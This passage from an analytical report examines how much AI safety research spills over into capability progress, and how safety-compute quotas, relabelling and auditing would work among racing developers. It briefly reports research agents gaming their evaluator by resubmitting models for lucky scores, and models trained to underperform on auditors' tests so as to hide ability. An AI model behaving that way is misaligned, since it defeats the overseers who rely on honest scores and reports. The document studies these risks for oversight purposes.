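| Cotton-Barratt | The requirement changes with capability, not with the date | Total investment determines the level reached | Not modelled separately |

The treatment of time caused most of the argument under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. The post claims that a small early gain can bring disaster much closer because progress compounds. A commenter replied that compounding adds nothing if capability grows exponentially. Suppose dC/dt = kC, and a discovery immediately raises C by a fraction g. Every later level then arrives earlier by

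ln(1 + g)/k,

however far away it is. That is exactly the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same gain. The commenter is right, and the result holds for any growth in which the pace depends only on the current level of capability.

An early gain shrinks if the pace of progress also depends on a compute stock that grows regardless of that gain. In Gan's model, a developer that gets a month ahead at the start of the takeoff period finishes only about 11 days early. Early gains could still grow if they attracted extra investment, which the simple equation leaves out.

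A discovery's effect also depends on how soon somebody else would have made it. Suppose a safety team finds a technique that makes capability research 5 percent faster. The technique brings later systems forward by about nine days if others would have found it six months later, and by nearly two months if they would have needed three years. Christiano thought other people would increasingly have had reason to develop preference training themselves. The post's counterexample is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning. By the post's account, this technique took a few years to spread beyond a small circle, and companies trained models to use it only after that.

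The post also warns that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher dismisses their own. This is a fair criticism of judging one project alone, but Christiano's product already covers all safety researchers together.

None of the rules treats reducing an overhang as a benefit. An overhang is the gap between what existing AI could do and what people have so far got it to do. Christiano argued that avoiding preference training would leave people underestimating AI for longer and lead to more abrupt change later. The post answers that closing the gap means discovering capabilities sooner. One commenter thought closing it was clearly good only if somebody would almost certainly close it anyway and closing it early wouldn't speed up later progress, for example by attracting more money.

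The rules also treat capability as a single quantity. *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* proposes improving AI's conceptual reasoning, meaning its reasoning about questions with no answer key, such as those in philosophy. The paper predicts that this will help safety research more than capability research. A rule that subtracts all capability progress at the same rate would count the improvement against the project, even though the improvement is how the project is supposed to make AI safer.

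## Evidence on how far real safety work advances capability

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the spillover coefficient, χ, so Gan's value of 0.2 is an assumption. The available evidence mostly concerns two other quantities that people easily mistake for χ.

There are two kinds of evidence. One is the correlation between safety scores and capability scores across many models. The other is how much more or less capable a model becomes when a developer applies a particular safety method. χ measures capability progress per unit of safety compute, so it depends on everything a safety team uses its compute for, including failed projects, and on what capability researchers later do with the results.

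Suppose a safety team uses 100 units of compute to try ten techniques. Nine have no effect on capability, and one helps as much as 20 extra units of capability compute. Testing that one technique would show a large effect, but χ is only 0.2, because the gain is divided by all 100 units. The correlation between safety and capability scores could be almost anything, because it depends on which models people compare.

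### Hendrycks and Mazeika's test

Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest testing whether a method improves the balance of safety to capabilities by comparing its effect on a safety score with its effect on scores that correlate with general capability. These capability scores include reward in Atari games and accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Their example is anomaly detection, in which an image classifier has to flag pictures unlike those it was trained on. They plot this ability against ImageNet accuracy for a range of models, and more accurate classifiers are generally better at it. A method counts as a real safety gain only if it makes a classifier better at detecting anomalies than this trend would predict from its accuracy.

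As a hypothetical example, suppose the trend is for detection scores to rise by half a point for every point of accuracy. A method that adds six points of accuracy and three of detection gains nothing beyond the trend. A method that adds one point of accuracy and six of detection gains 6 − 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 points of detection beyond the trend.

That method still adds a point of accuracy, so a project can pass the test despite having a capability externality. The test also leaves out the compute the research used, so it can't produce a value for χ.

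### Correlations across models

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined existing safety benchmarks to find which scores a developer could raise just by training a larger model. The developer could then present ordinary capability progress as safety progress.

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They gave each model a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across models. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated how closely its ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. Capability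 benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, and the researchers counted anything below 40 percent as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
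| Discrim-Eval | treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the answer a user wants to hear | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge correlate with capability while scores on tests of moral behaviour often don't, though they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

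These correlations show which scores rise as models become more capable, but not whether safety research makes models more capable. A team might raise a model's ETHICS score by training it on moral dilemmas without changing anything else about it. Another team might study sycophancy, where the correlation is negative, and discover a training method that improves models in general. A correlation therefore puts neither an upper nor a lower limit on χ.

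Across language models, the Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, has a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy. The score mixes calibration with a model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so more capable models score better even if they are no better calibrated. With a purer measure of calibration error, the correlation falls to 20.1 percent. But Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare several techniques on one model.

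### What newer benchmark studies add

Later work partly supports this. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers meant to measure. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour agreed more closely with rankings on capability tests than with one another. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

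But some of this agreement may come from how the tests ask and mark their questions. Desai and colleagues found that rankings from tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal agreed more closely when both tests used a language model as the judge. Having this in common predicted agreement better than measuring the same concept did. For instance, a multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests.

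*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), by five independent researchers, found a less consistent link between safety and capability. It compared up to 22 models' scores on two knowledge tests with their behaviour. More knowledgeable models tended to complete more customer-service tasks (correlation 0.60), but they were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44) and hardly better at resisting jailbreaks (0.08), which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. In a larger sample of about 40 models, the two safety correlations became −0.16 and 0.34, though the uncertainty was wide enough to allow for no change.

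The measured correlation between safety and capability also depends on which safety score is used. One benchmark asks models to recognise unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents. Its official score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but the share of harmless records that models correctly identified had a correlation of only 0.16. Correlations from small samples can also be unreliable. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores with seven models, and 0.02 with 18.

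*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and user-rated general ability. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) re-examines Ren and colleagues' data on safety benchmarks that seemed distinct from capability, and finds very low correlations among many of them, apart from three jailbreak tests. The relation between safety and capability scores therefore varies a lot across safety properties, and a single average would hide most of that variation.

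### Human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case in which safety researchers helped develop a technique that made AI products more useful. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on it between 2017 and 2020. His argument starts from the view that the simplest plausible strategies for alignment involve people judging what an AI does. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a forum post, also records his argument that a basic solution makes it easier to work on harder alignment problems. But in his own post, Christiano rejects the idea that every advance in RLHF is an advance in alignment.

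His critics point to ChatGPT. One of them, commenting on the post, called it by far the most successful AI product to date and thought it could plausibly have brought in $10 billion of investment. The same discussion includes a guess that AI investment in 2023 totaled $200 billion to $500 billion, so ChatGPT's contribution would be 2 to 5 percent. Gan's χ leaves out this effect on investment, because the compute stock in the model grows at the same rate whatever safety researchers discover.

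Christiano doubts that the technique depended on safety researchers. In comments on the post, he attributes ChatGPT to John Schulman's team at OpenAI. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and, Christiano says, would have moved to language models after the success of GPT-3 anyway. He thinks that if companies had not adopted human feedback, the most likely reason would be that cruder alternatives worked just as well.

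A critic replied that human feedback is more flexible than training on examples of good answers, so the alternatives would have been worse. The critic added that Schulman was motivated by safety. If concern about safety drew him to the technique, his work is part of the safety research whose side effects are in question, and it is not evidence of what people not motivated by safety would have done.

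Another argument in the discussion is that earlier chatbots failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker. Ren and colleagues' results give this some support. On MT-Bench, some of the best base models, which have had no chat training, scored higher than many chat models. This is weak evidence about a commercial product, though, since people may not enjoy using a model that does well on a benchmark.

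Christiano finds another objection to his work more compelling, which is that most of the follow-up research didn't go well with GPT-3 and seems to have succeeded only later. Safety researchers might therefore have lost little by starting later. If so, the early work had less benefit, but its effect on capabilities was the same.

He is probably right that somebody else would have developed the technique, but the size of the spillover depends on how much later that would have happened. With Gan's ε = 1/2, using 1 percent more compute for capability research over a year adds about 1.8 days' worth of progress. A safety project that uses as much compute as that extra 1 percent has a coefficient of 1 if it brings capability forward by 1.8 days, 0.2 if it brings it forward by about nine hours, and about 16 if it brings it forward by a month. One widely adopted technique could therefore account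 for most of the spillover from safety research, and an estimate from a period without one could be much too low.

### Interpretability, evaluation and oversight

The language-model design H3 drew on earlier interpretability work. But one case can't establish a rate, and people have more reason to write about research that helped capabilities than about research that didn't. An estimate of the rate would have to count the compute used for all interpretability work in those years, including work that led to no advance.

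Evaluations don't themselves make a model more capable, but they give developers a score to raise. GPQA's makers hoped its very difficult science questions would help researchers study how experts can get truthful answers from AI systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues found that GPQA scores had a 77.7 percent correlation with capability, and by 2026 Wang and colleagues were using GPQA as half of their capability measure. Writing such questions takes a lot of experts' time but very little compute, so χ is a poor measure of any spillover from them.

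*Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists about research priorities in AI reliability and security. One respondent worried that forecasting what future models will be able to do would also enable dual-use advances that offset its safety benefits. The respondent suggested directing support to independent researchers and academic laboratories, and giving them access to the most advanced models.

Researchers who study how to oversee stronger models try to provide reliable feedback on tasks that people can't judge unaided. A developer can use the same feedback to make a model better at those tasks. Ren and colleagues argue that many oversight methods amount to general capability improvements, because researchers test them by accuracy in mathematics and question answering. That criticism is fair for experiments that report only accuracy. But the oversight datasets Ren and colleagues examined, GPQA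 and QuALITY, are both question-answering tests, so their high correlations with capability are unsurprising. To find out what an oversight method adds, researchers would have to train the same model twice with equal compute, once with the method and once with ordinary feedback.

### Automated safety research

AI agents can now do some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them try to mitigate ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and obeying jailbreaks, in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

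Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, and proposed a training method in a short paper. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks, and the agent used the result to choose what to try next.

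For all ten failures, the top method improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced safety researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas, and each automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a test closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

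These results do not measure the capability externality, because the evaluator tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following only to catch losses. The evaluator rejected a method if the trained model's 95 percent confidence interval on any of these tests fell entirely below the original model's. A method that greatly improved the model's mathematics would have passed just as one that changed nothing would.

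The rejected methods at least show that safety work can reduce capability. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and improved the safety score. A developer can leave out methods that reduce its model's capability and keep those that increase it, so these losses don't simply cancel gains from other projects.

The agents' software may have more effect on capability research than the methods the agents found. Chen and colleagues published the code, so other people could replace the safety benchmarks with capability benchmarks and keep the rest of the loop, though Chen and colleagues didn't try this. They worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also suggests that automation could speed up both kinds of research, and that safety may be harder to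 accelerate because it is harder to measure. But developers already use AI heavily in capability research, so one more published system probably adds little.

Automation could reduce χ while increasing the capability progress that safety research causes. If automation doubled the capability progress from a unit of safety compute and tripled the progress from a unit of capability compute, χ would fall from 0.2 to about 0.13, because it is the ratio of the first to the second.

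The benefits of automated safety research may also be harder to verify than the capability gains it produces. A developer can check those gains with tests. But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated safety research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. If the safety findings are wrong, capabilities still advance faster, but the planner doesn't get the expected protection.

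### Why compute accounts can't settle the question

Better records of how laboratories use compute would help to estimate χ, but they wouldn't be enough. Existing labels, including Anthropic's, are rough, and Gan notes that published figures for research spending include some safety work.

One training run can also serve both safety and capability, and χ then depends on how the run is classified. Suppose a developer uses 10 units of compute to train a model on human preferences, and this advances capability as much as 4 units of capability compute would. The developer also uses 10 units for safety research with no side effect. For this same research, χ is 4/20 = 0.2 if the whole training run counts as safety research, 2/15 (about 0.13) if half of it does, and zero if the run counts as capability research.

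Even perfect labels would show only how much compute went into each kind of research. To estimate χ, researchers also need to see how capability progress changes when the split between them changes. In Gan's model, the pace of progress depends on x + χs. If a laboratory always has one safety chip for every ten capability chips, this sum equals x(1 + 0.1χ), and its rate of progress can't distinguish a high χ from a slightly more productive research programme.

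Changes in the proportions would also be hard to interpret. If χ is 0.2, abandoning safety research and leaving those chips idle would slow the progress of a laboratory with Gan's full-speed shares by only about 1 percent. Better algorithms, new staff and growing compute would easily hide a change that small.

An estimate of the spillover would still be valuable to a planner. Gan considers a planner who must choose constant shares without knowing which of 13 versions of the safety technology is correct. With the usual service budget and full redeployment, not knowing raises the probability of catastrophe by up to 5.90 percentage points compared with an informed choice. Knowing whether there is any spillover would remove this increase, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive would leave it unchanged. When there is spillover, safety research brings better models to customers sooner,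 which makes up for part of the service they lose, so an informed planner could do more safety research within the same budget.

### An experiment that could estimate χ

Automated researchers make a direct experiment fairly cheap. The experimenters would start many research programmes with the same model and the same kind of agents, and assign each at random to one of four compute budgets. Capability agents could read the safety agents' reports and reuse their code, since much of the spillover may come through ideas. The experimenters would then measure how fast each programme's model improves on a broad set of capability tests that the agents never see.

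The table gives the pace that Gan's formula predicts if χ is 0.2 and ε is 1/2.

| Budget | Capability compute | Safety compute | Predicted pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| More capability research | 200 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Added safety research | 100 | 100 | 1.10 |
| Safety research only | 0 | 100 | 0.45 |

Doubling the capability compute shows how strongly progress responds to compute, which gives ε. Let r be the pace with added safety research, relative to the baseline. Since that budget has equal amounts of the two kinds of compute,

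χ = r^(1/ε) − 1.

With r = 1.095 and ε = 1/2, the estimate is 0.2. If r were 0.03 lower or higher, the estimate would be about 0.13 or 0.27, respectively.

The programmes with only safety research would test whether safety and capability compute have additive effects on capability. If safety research advances capability only by making capability research more productive, these programmes should make no capability progress.

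If identical programmes typically differ by about 10 percent in pace, an experiment with 18 programmes per budget would have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a χ of 0.2 from zero. With 20 units of added safety compute instead of 100, it would need about 400 programmes per budget. Chen and colleagues report that each agent cost roughly $4 an hour. At that price, running 72 programmes with five agents each for 48 hours would cost about $70,000, plus the cost of the chips for training. The agents would need monitoring, because Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of their trials, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

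This experiment would measure χ for small models, short projects and safety problems that have benchmarks. It could miss ideas that take years to prove useful. To look for those, a large developer could list the techniques in its current model that came from safety teams and train smaller models without each one. If leaving them all out lowers capability as much as removing 3 units of capability compute, and the safety teams used 20 units, χ is 0.15. The developer would then have to reduce this figure to account for techniques that other people would soon have found, and the size of that reduction would be hard to agree on, as it has been for human feedback.

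## Safety-compute quotas when developers compete

An AI company bears only part of the harm from a capability externality, so it may choose safety projects that help its products and do too little other safety research. One remedy is a quota that requires every developer to reserve a minimum share of its compute for safety research. But a developer can fill the quota with the most commercially useful safety work, or with capability research labelled as safety research.

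### What the side effect is worth to a developer

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers racing through the takeoff period. A catastrophe caused by any one of them destroys what all three stood to gain, but each developer counts only its own loss, a third of the total. Finishing early also improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize.

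Gan sets the strength of this contest so that the three developers choose to put half of their compute into capability research. At that level, a developer gains about 2.75 percent of its stake by finishing a month earlier. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from receiving the prize sooner and the rest from better odds of winning it. The developer loses about as much from the added hazard, so it has no reason to speed up or slow down. But the three developers together lose 8.3 percent of a stake from that hazard.

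Safety research has no spillover in this model, but the same numbers can be used to estimate how a developer would value it. Suppose two safety projects each lower the industry's cumulative hazard by 0.004, and one also brings the developer's completion date forward by three days. Each project is worth about 0.4 percent of the developer's stake to that developer, because its gain from finishing three days sooner cancels its share of the added hazard. For the three developers together, the project without the side effect is worth 1.2 percent of a stake and the other is worth 0.4 percent.

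Gan leaves out what developers earn from customers along the way. If the second project also improves a product, the developer will prefer it, even though it is worth a third as much to the group. People outside the three companies lose even more from this choice, since their losses aren't in the calculation.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a similar split in what companies do now. Competition should push them to prevent many kinds of accident because customers want reliable products, which makes safety spending hard to separate from spending on quality. But the paper argues that companies neglect forward-looking research on rare catastrophes. If that is right, the safety work developers choose probably has a higher spillover coefficient than the work a planner would choose.

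### Reserving compute for safety research

The most developed quota proposal comes from the AI Futures Project. It would require each leading US developer to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. A developer could donate the safety compute to outside non-profit groups instead of using it itself.

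A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because the developer knows much more about the work and most projects mix the two. The AI Futures Project would therefore make developers publish what they do with the safety compute. A developer that used it for capability research would pay for all of the compute and share the results with its competitors.

If developers had to publish everything, safety researchers would avoid experimenting on a company's newest models when that meant revealing how those models work, and their research would become less relevant. So the proposal requires developers to publish all results but lets them withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions, and the auditors would make sure that any capability progress still became public.

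The minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if developers spent all of it on capabilities. The government would raise it towards 25 percent once the rules were producing safety progress without too much capability progress. The AI Futures Project also considers an alternative without publication, in which auditors judge whether the work is really safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using the work's capability findings. The minimum would then depend on the size of the capability side effect.

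In its own forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 percent of compute used for safety advances capability as much as another 5 percent used for capability research. That is a spillover coefficient of 5/25 = 0.2, the same as Gan's. Both values are assumptions, so their agreement is not evidence that 0.2 is right.

A coefficient of 0.2 matters much more under this quota than in the allocations considered so far, because it doubles the compute that effectively goes to capability. With the proposed shares, Gan's takeoff model gives completion at month 33.1 without spillover and month 28.3 with it. Spillover raises the probability of catastrophe from about 12 percent to 19 percent. Both figures are far below the 75 percent at full speed, but the increase is seven percentage points, compared with about one in the earlier allocations.

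Seven points is probably too high, because adding the two kinds of compute together is least plausible when so little goes to capability research. Without the spillover, though, the quota would delay completion by 15 months, past Gan's 12-month deadline.

### When rivals read the results

Publishing a safety project shares its capability findings as well as its safety findings. Suppose three equal developers follow the quota, publish everything at once and never duplicate one another's work. If only the capability findings were useful to the others, each developer would finish at month 23.7, and the probability of catastrophe would rise from 19 to about 29 percent. If the safety findings were equally useful to all three, the probability would instead fall to about 10 percent. Real developers would duplicate a lot of work, so both effects would be smaller, but publication looks harmful only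 if safety findings are much less useful to other developers than capability findings.

Publication also changes what a developer gains from capability research. Gan considers an ideal case in which every developer publishes every capability finding immediately. No developer can then get ahead of the others, and each developer's research adds to the hazard from all three. The developers slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly, which lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 69.

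A safety quota would achieve much less than this, because developers could still keep the rest of their research private. Developers could also gain by delaying publication. In Gan's race, each month's head start raises a developer's odds against a rival by about 8 percent, so publishing three months late raises them by about a quarter.

Foreign developers can also read published work, which is partly why the AI Futures Project limits its domestic publication rule to safety research. It would favour publishing all AI research under an international agreement, but is less keen on the United States doing so alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country six months behind the leader that initially gets about 81 percent of its progress from the leader's findings.

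Safety research can also make such an agreement last longer. In one of Gan's examples, two countries can sustain a pause on capability research for 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if each can verify that the other is doing matching safety research. But Gan assumes that safety research does not advance capability. If the spillover coefficient were positive, both countries' capabilities would keep advancing during the pause, and each country would have to check that the other's safety programme was not advancing capability faster than its own.

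### Capability research under a safety label

A developer could meet a quota without changing much of what it does. It could count the preference training it already does to improve its products, then use the compute this frees for capability research. It could train a stronger model and describe the training run as preparation for safety tests. Or it could develop better ways to judge a model's answers, call this oversight research, and use them to train the model to write better code.

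The requirement to serve customers has a similar loophole. The AI Futures Project points out that an outside company could buy access to a model, use it to generate training data and send the data back to the developer. The developer would record the compute as serving customers, even though it was used to build the next model. The proposal would therefore forbid developers from buying AI-generated data from outside the company or training on customers' data.

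Relabelling does more damage than spillover from genuine safety research, because it speeds up capability and also removes safety research. The table shows results from Gan's takeoff model for different amounts of relabelling. In every row, customers get 70 percent of compute, the declared safety share is 25 percent, and χ is 0.2 for genuine safety research.

| Part of the quota relabelled | Genuine safety share | Completion | Probability of catastrophe |
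|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | month 28.3 | 19% |
| Half | 12.5% | month 23.7 | 45% |
| Four fifths | 5% | month 22.0 | 66% |

In the last row, the developer does the same share of safety research as before the quota. The probability of catastrophe is still lower than at full speed, because the 70 percent minimum for customers limits how much compute the developer can divert. If the developer relabelled the whole quota and did no dedicated safety research, the probability would be about 92 percent, which is higher than with no quota.

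### What an auditor would need to see

An auditor who saw only the company's totals couldn't detect any of this. The AI Futures Project wants auditors to have the same kind of access as a trusted employee, including complete records of the jobs run on the safety compute. An auditor could then compare the published results with these records and look for experiments the company left out.

The auditor would also have to track how results are used outside the safety team. If the next commercial model uses a technique developed on safety compute, the auditor needs to know whether the company published the technique and how much it helped. For customer service, the auditor must check that the customers are truly outside the company and that their data is not used for training.

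Finally, the auditor needs to test models that the company hasn't released. If capability is rising faster than expected from the declared shares, the shares or the regulator's assumptions about spillover are wrong. A company might train a model to do badly on these tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks, to see whether hidden ability appears, and by using AI to review the company's research records.

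None of this is far beyond existing practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, has already had employee-level access at Anthropic. But the AI Futures Project lists compute allocations among the things companies could start sharing voluntarily or the government could make them share, which implies that no federal rule yet required this.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by six AI and chip companies in September 2026, would not by itself enable a regulator to determine whether a developer had met a safety quota. By Gan's account, it calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, sets no penalties, lets each company choose its research share, and does not require the companies to publish their audit results. State or foreign law could require more.

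### How racing developers respond to a quota

In Gan's race, if a government perfectly enforces a minimum safety share but doesn't limit capability research, developers speed up. Each developer had been holding back because going faster would add hazard. More safety knowledge reduces that added hazard, while an early finish is worth as much as before. So developers choose a larger capability share, using compute that would have served customers.

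This behavioural response occurs even if the safety work produces no capability progress, whereas a capability externality occurs even if nobody changes any decision. The table separates the two effects by combining Gan's results for racing developers with calculations from the takeoff model.

| Safety share | Capability share fixed at 50%, no spillover | Capability share fixed at 50%, χ = 0.2 | Developers choose their capability share, no spillover |
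|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 65.4% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 45.9% | 47.3% | 53.6% |

At a 25 percent safety share, the spillover adds 1.4 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe and the developers' response adds 7.7. The response cancels about a quarter of the reduction that the safety research would otherwise achieve. Developers react similarly if safety research becomes more productive. When Gan makes it 25 percent more productive, the probability would fall from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept their shares unchanged. But racing developers raise their capability share from 50 to 61 percent, so the probability falls only to 66 percent.

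These responses may be too strong, because Gan's developers don't consider customer revenue. A company that loses sales whenever it moves chips into research would be more reluctant to move them. Developers in the model also choose one share for the whole takeoff period, so they can't react to a rival's progress.

The 70 percent minimum for customers in the AI Futures Project's proposal would prevent this response, because a developer with 25 percent in safety research could put no more than 5 percent into capability research. The developer would still want to go faster, and relabelling would be one of the few ways left. A stricter cap on capability research therefore makes good auditing more important.

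The probability of catastrophe also depends on whether every developer follows the rule. With safety research at its usual 5 percent, Gan finds that limiting capability research to 5 percent at all three developers lowers the probability to 40 percent. If only one developer accepts the limit, its rivals reduce their capability research slightly, to 44 percent, and the probability is 65 percent.

### Safer systems and earlier deployment

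Developers can also respond to safety progress by deploying systems they would otherwise have held back. Economists call this risk compensation, and another example is a driver who goes faster in a safer car.

A small invented model shows how far it can go. A developer has S units of safety work and chooses to deploy a system of capability C, which avoids catastrophe with probability e^(−C/S). If there is no catastrophe, the developer gets C from the system plus 1 from everything else it values. It maximises

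(C + 1)e^(−C/S),

and the best choice is C = S − 1. With 2 units of safety work it deploys a system of capability 1, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 61 percent. With 4 units it deploys a system of capability 3, and the chance falls to 47 percent. Doubling the safety work has made catastrophe more likely, although it produced no capability progress at all.

The result depends on the developer having something more powerful to deploy. If 3 is the highest capability anyone can build, doubling the safety work again, to 8 units, raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe to 69 percent.

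In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach a similar conclusion about states competing over risky technologies. Risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of making the riskiest versions safer when the competitors are not yet deploying them. For AI, this suggests that safety research is most likely to backfire while developers are holding back a system because they think it is too dangerous.

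*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or too late because they are waiting to learn from a rival's experience. A firm that expects to learn about safety from its rivals has less reason to do safety research itself, which is an argument for a quota even when firms aren't racing to deploy.

### Whether richer developers are safer

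Some people see a benefit when safety work also makes a developer more capable. They reason that a more capable developer earns more and can buy more compute, so it may be able to spend more on later safety research without falling behind its competitors.

Work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives the argument some support when there are few developers. In their race model, giving every firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner. It also makes the outcome safer if the number of firms is below a critical level, and more dangerous if it is above that level. Dziuda, a co-author, told UChicago Harris (2026) that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The paper's abstract describes safety work as slowing a firm down and doesn't mention any spillover.

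Gan's race also becomes more dangerous with more developers, even though each keeps the same amount of compute. The probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four. A rule that drove smaller developers out of the market could therefore lower the risk in both models, apart from any effect on how much safety research the remaining developers do.

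*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* gives a more exact condition for when a larger budget helps. A developer's performance rises with the compute it uses for performance, with elasticity β. The odds that it avoids disaster rise with safety compute, with elasticity α, and fall as performance rises, with elasticity θ. If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, it multiplies those odds by

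c^(α − θβ).

More compute makes the developer safer only if α is greater than θβ. Suppose α and β are both 1/2 and the developer starts with a 75 percent chance of avoiding disaster. Doubling its compute raises that chance to 78 percent if θ is 0.5, but lowers it to 72 percent if θ is 1.5. When the developers are identical, the same condition determines whether cheaper compute makes the race safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager established this by solving many numerical cases, without a general proof.

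Safety compute has no effect on performance in their model. Adding Gan's spillover term would leave the condition unchanged, because doubling both kinds of compute also doubles the sum x + χs. The budget argument therefore depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given level of safety grows as systems improve, and a positive spillover coefficient does not strengthen it.

The argument works better for a single developer with an overwhelming lead. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidized developer can concentrate on safety. A modest subsidy can make disaster more likely. Jensen explains in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the work, that a small lead may be especially dangerous because the developers behind may try to catch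 up by neglecting safety.

The spillover from ordinary safety research is much closer to the modest subsidy. With χ at 0.2, a developer that doubles its safety share by taking the compute from its customers gains three days. This improves its odds against each rival in Gan's race by less than 1 percent, far too little for it to ignore them.
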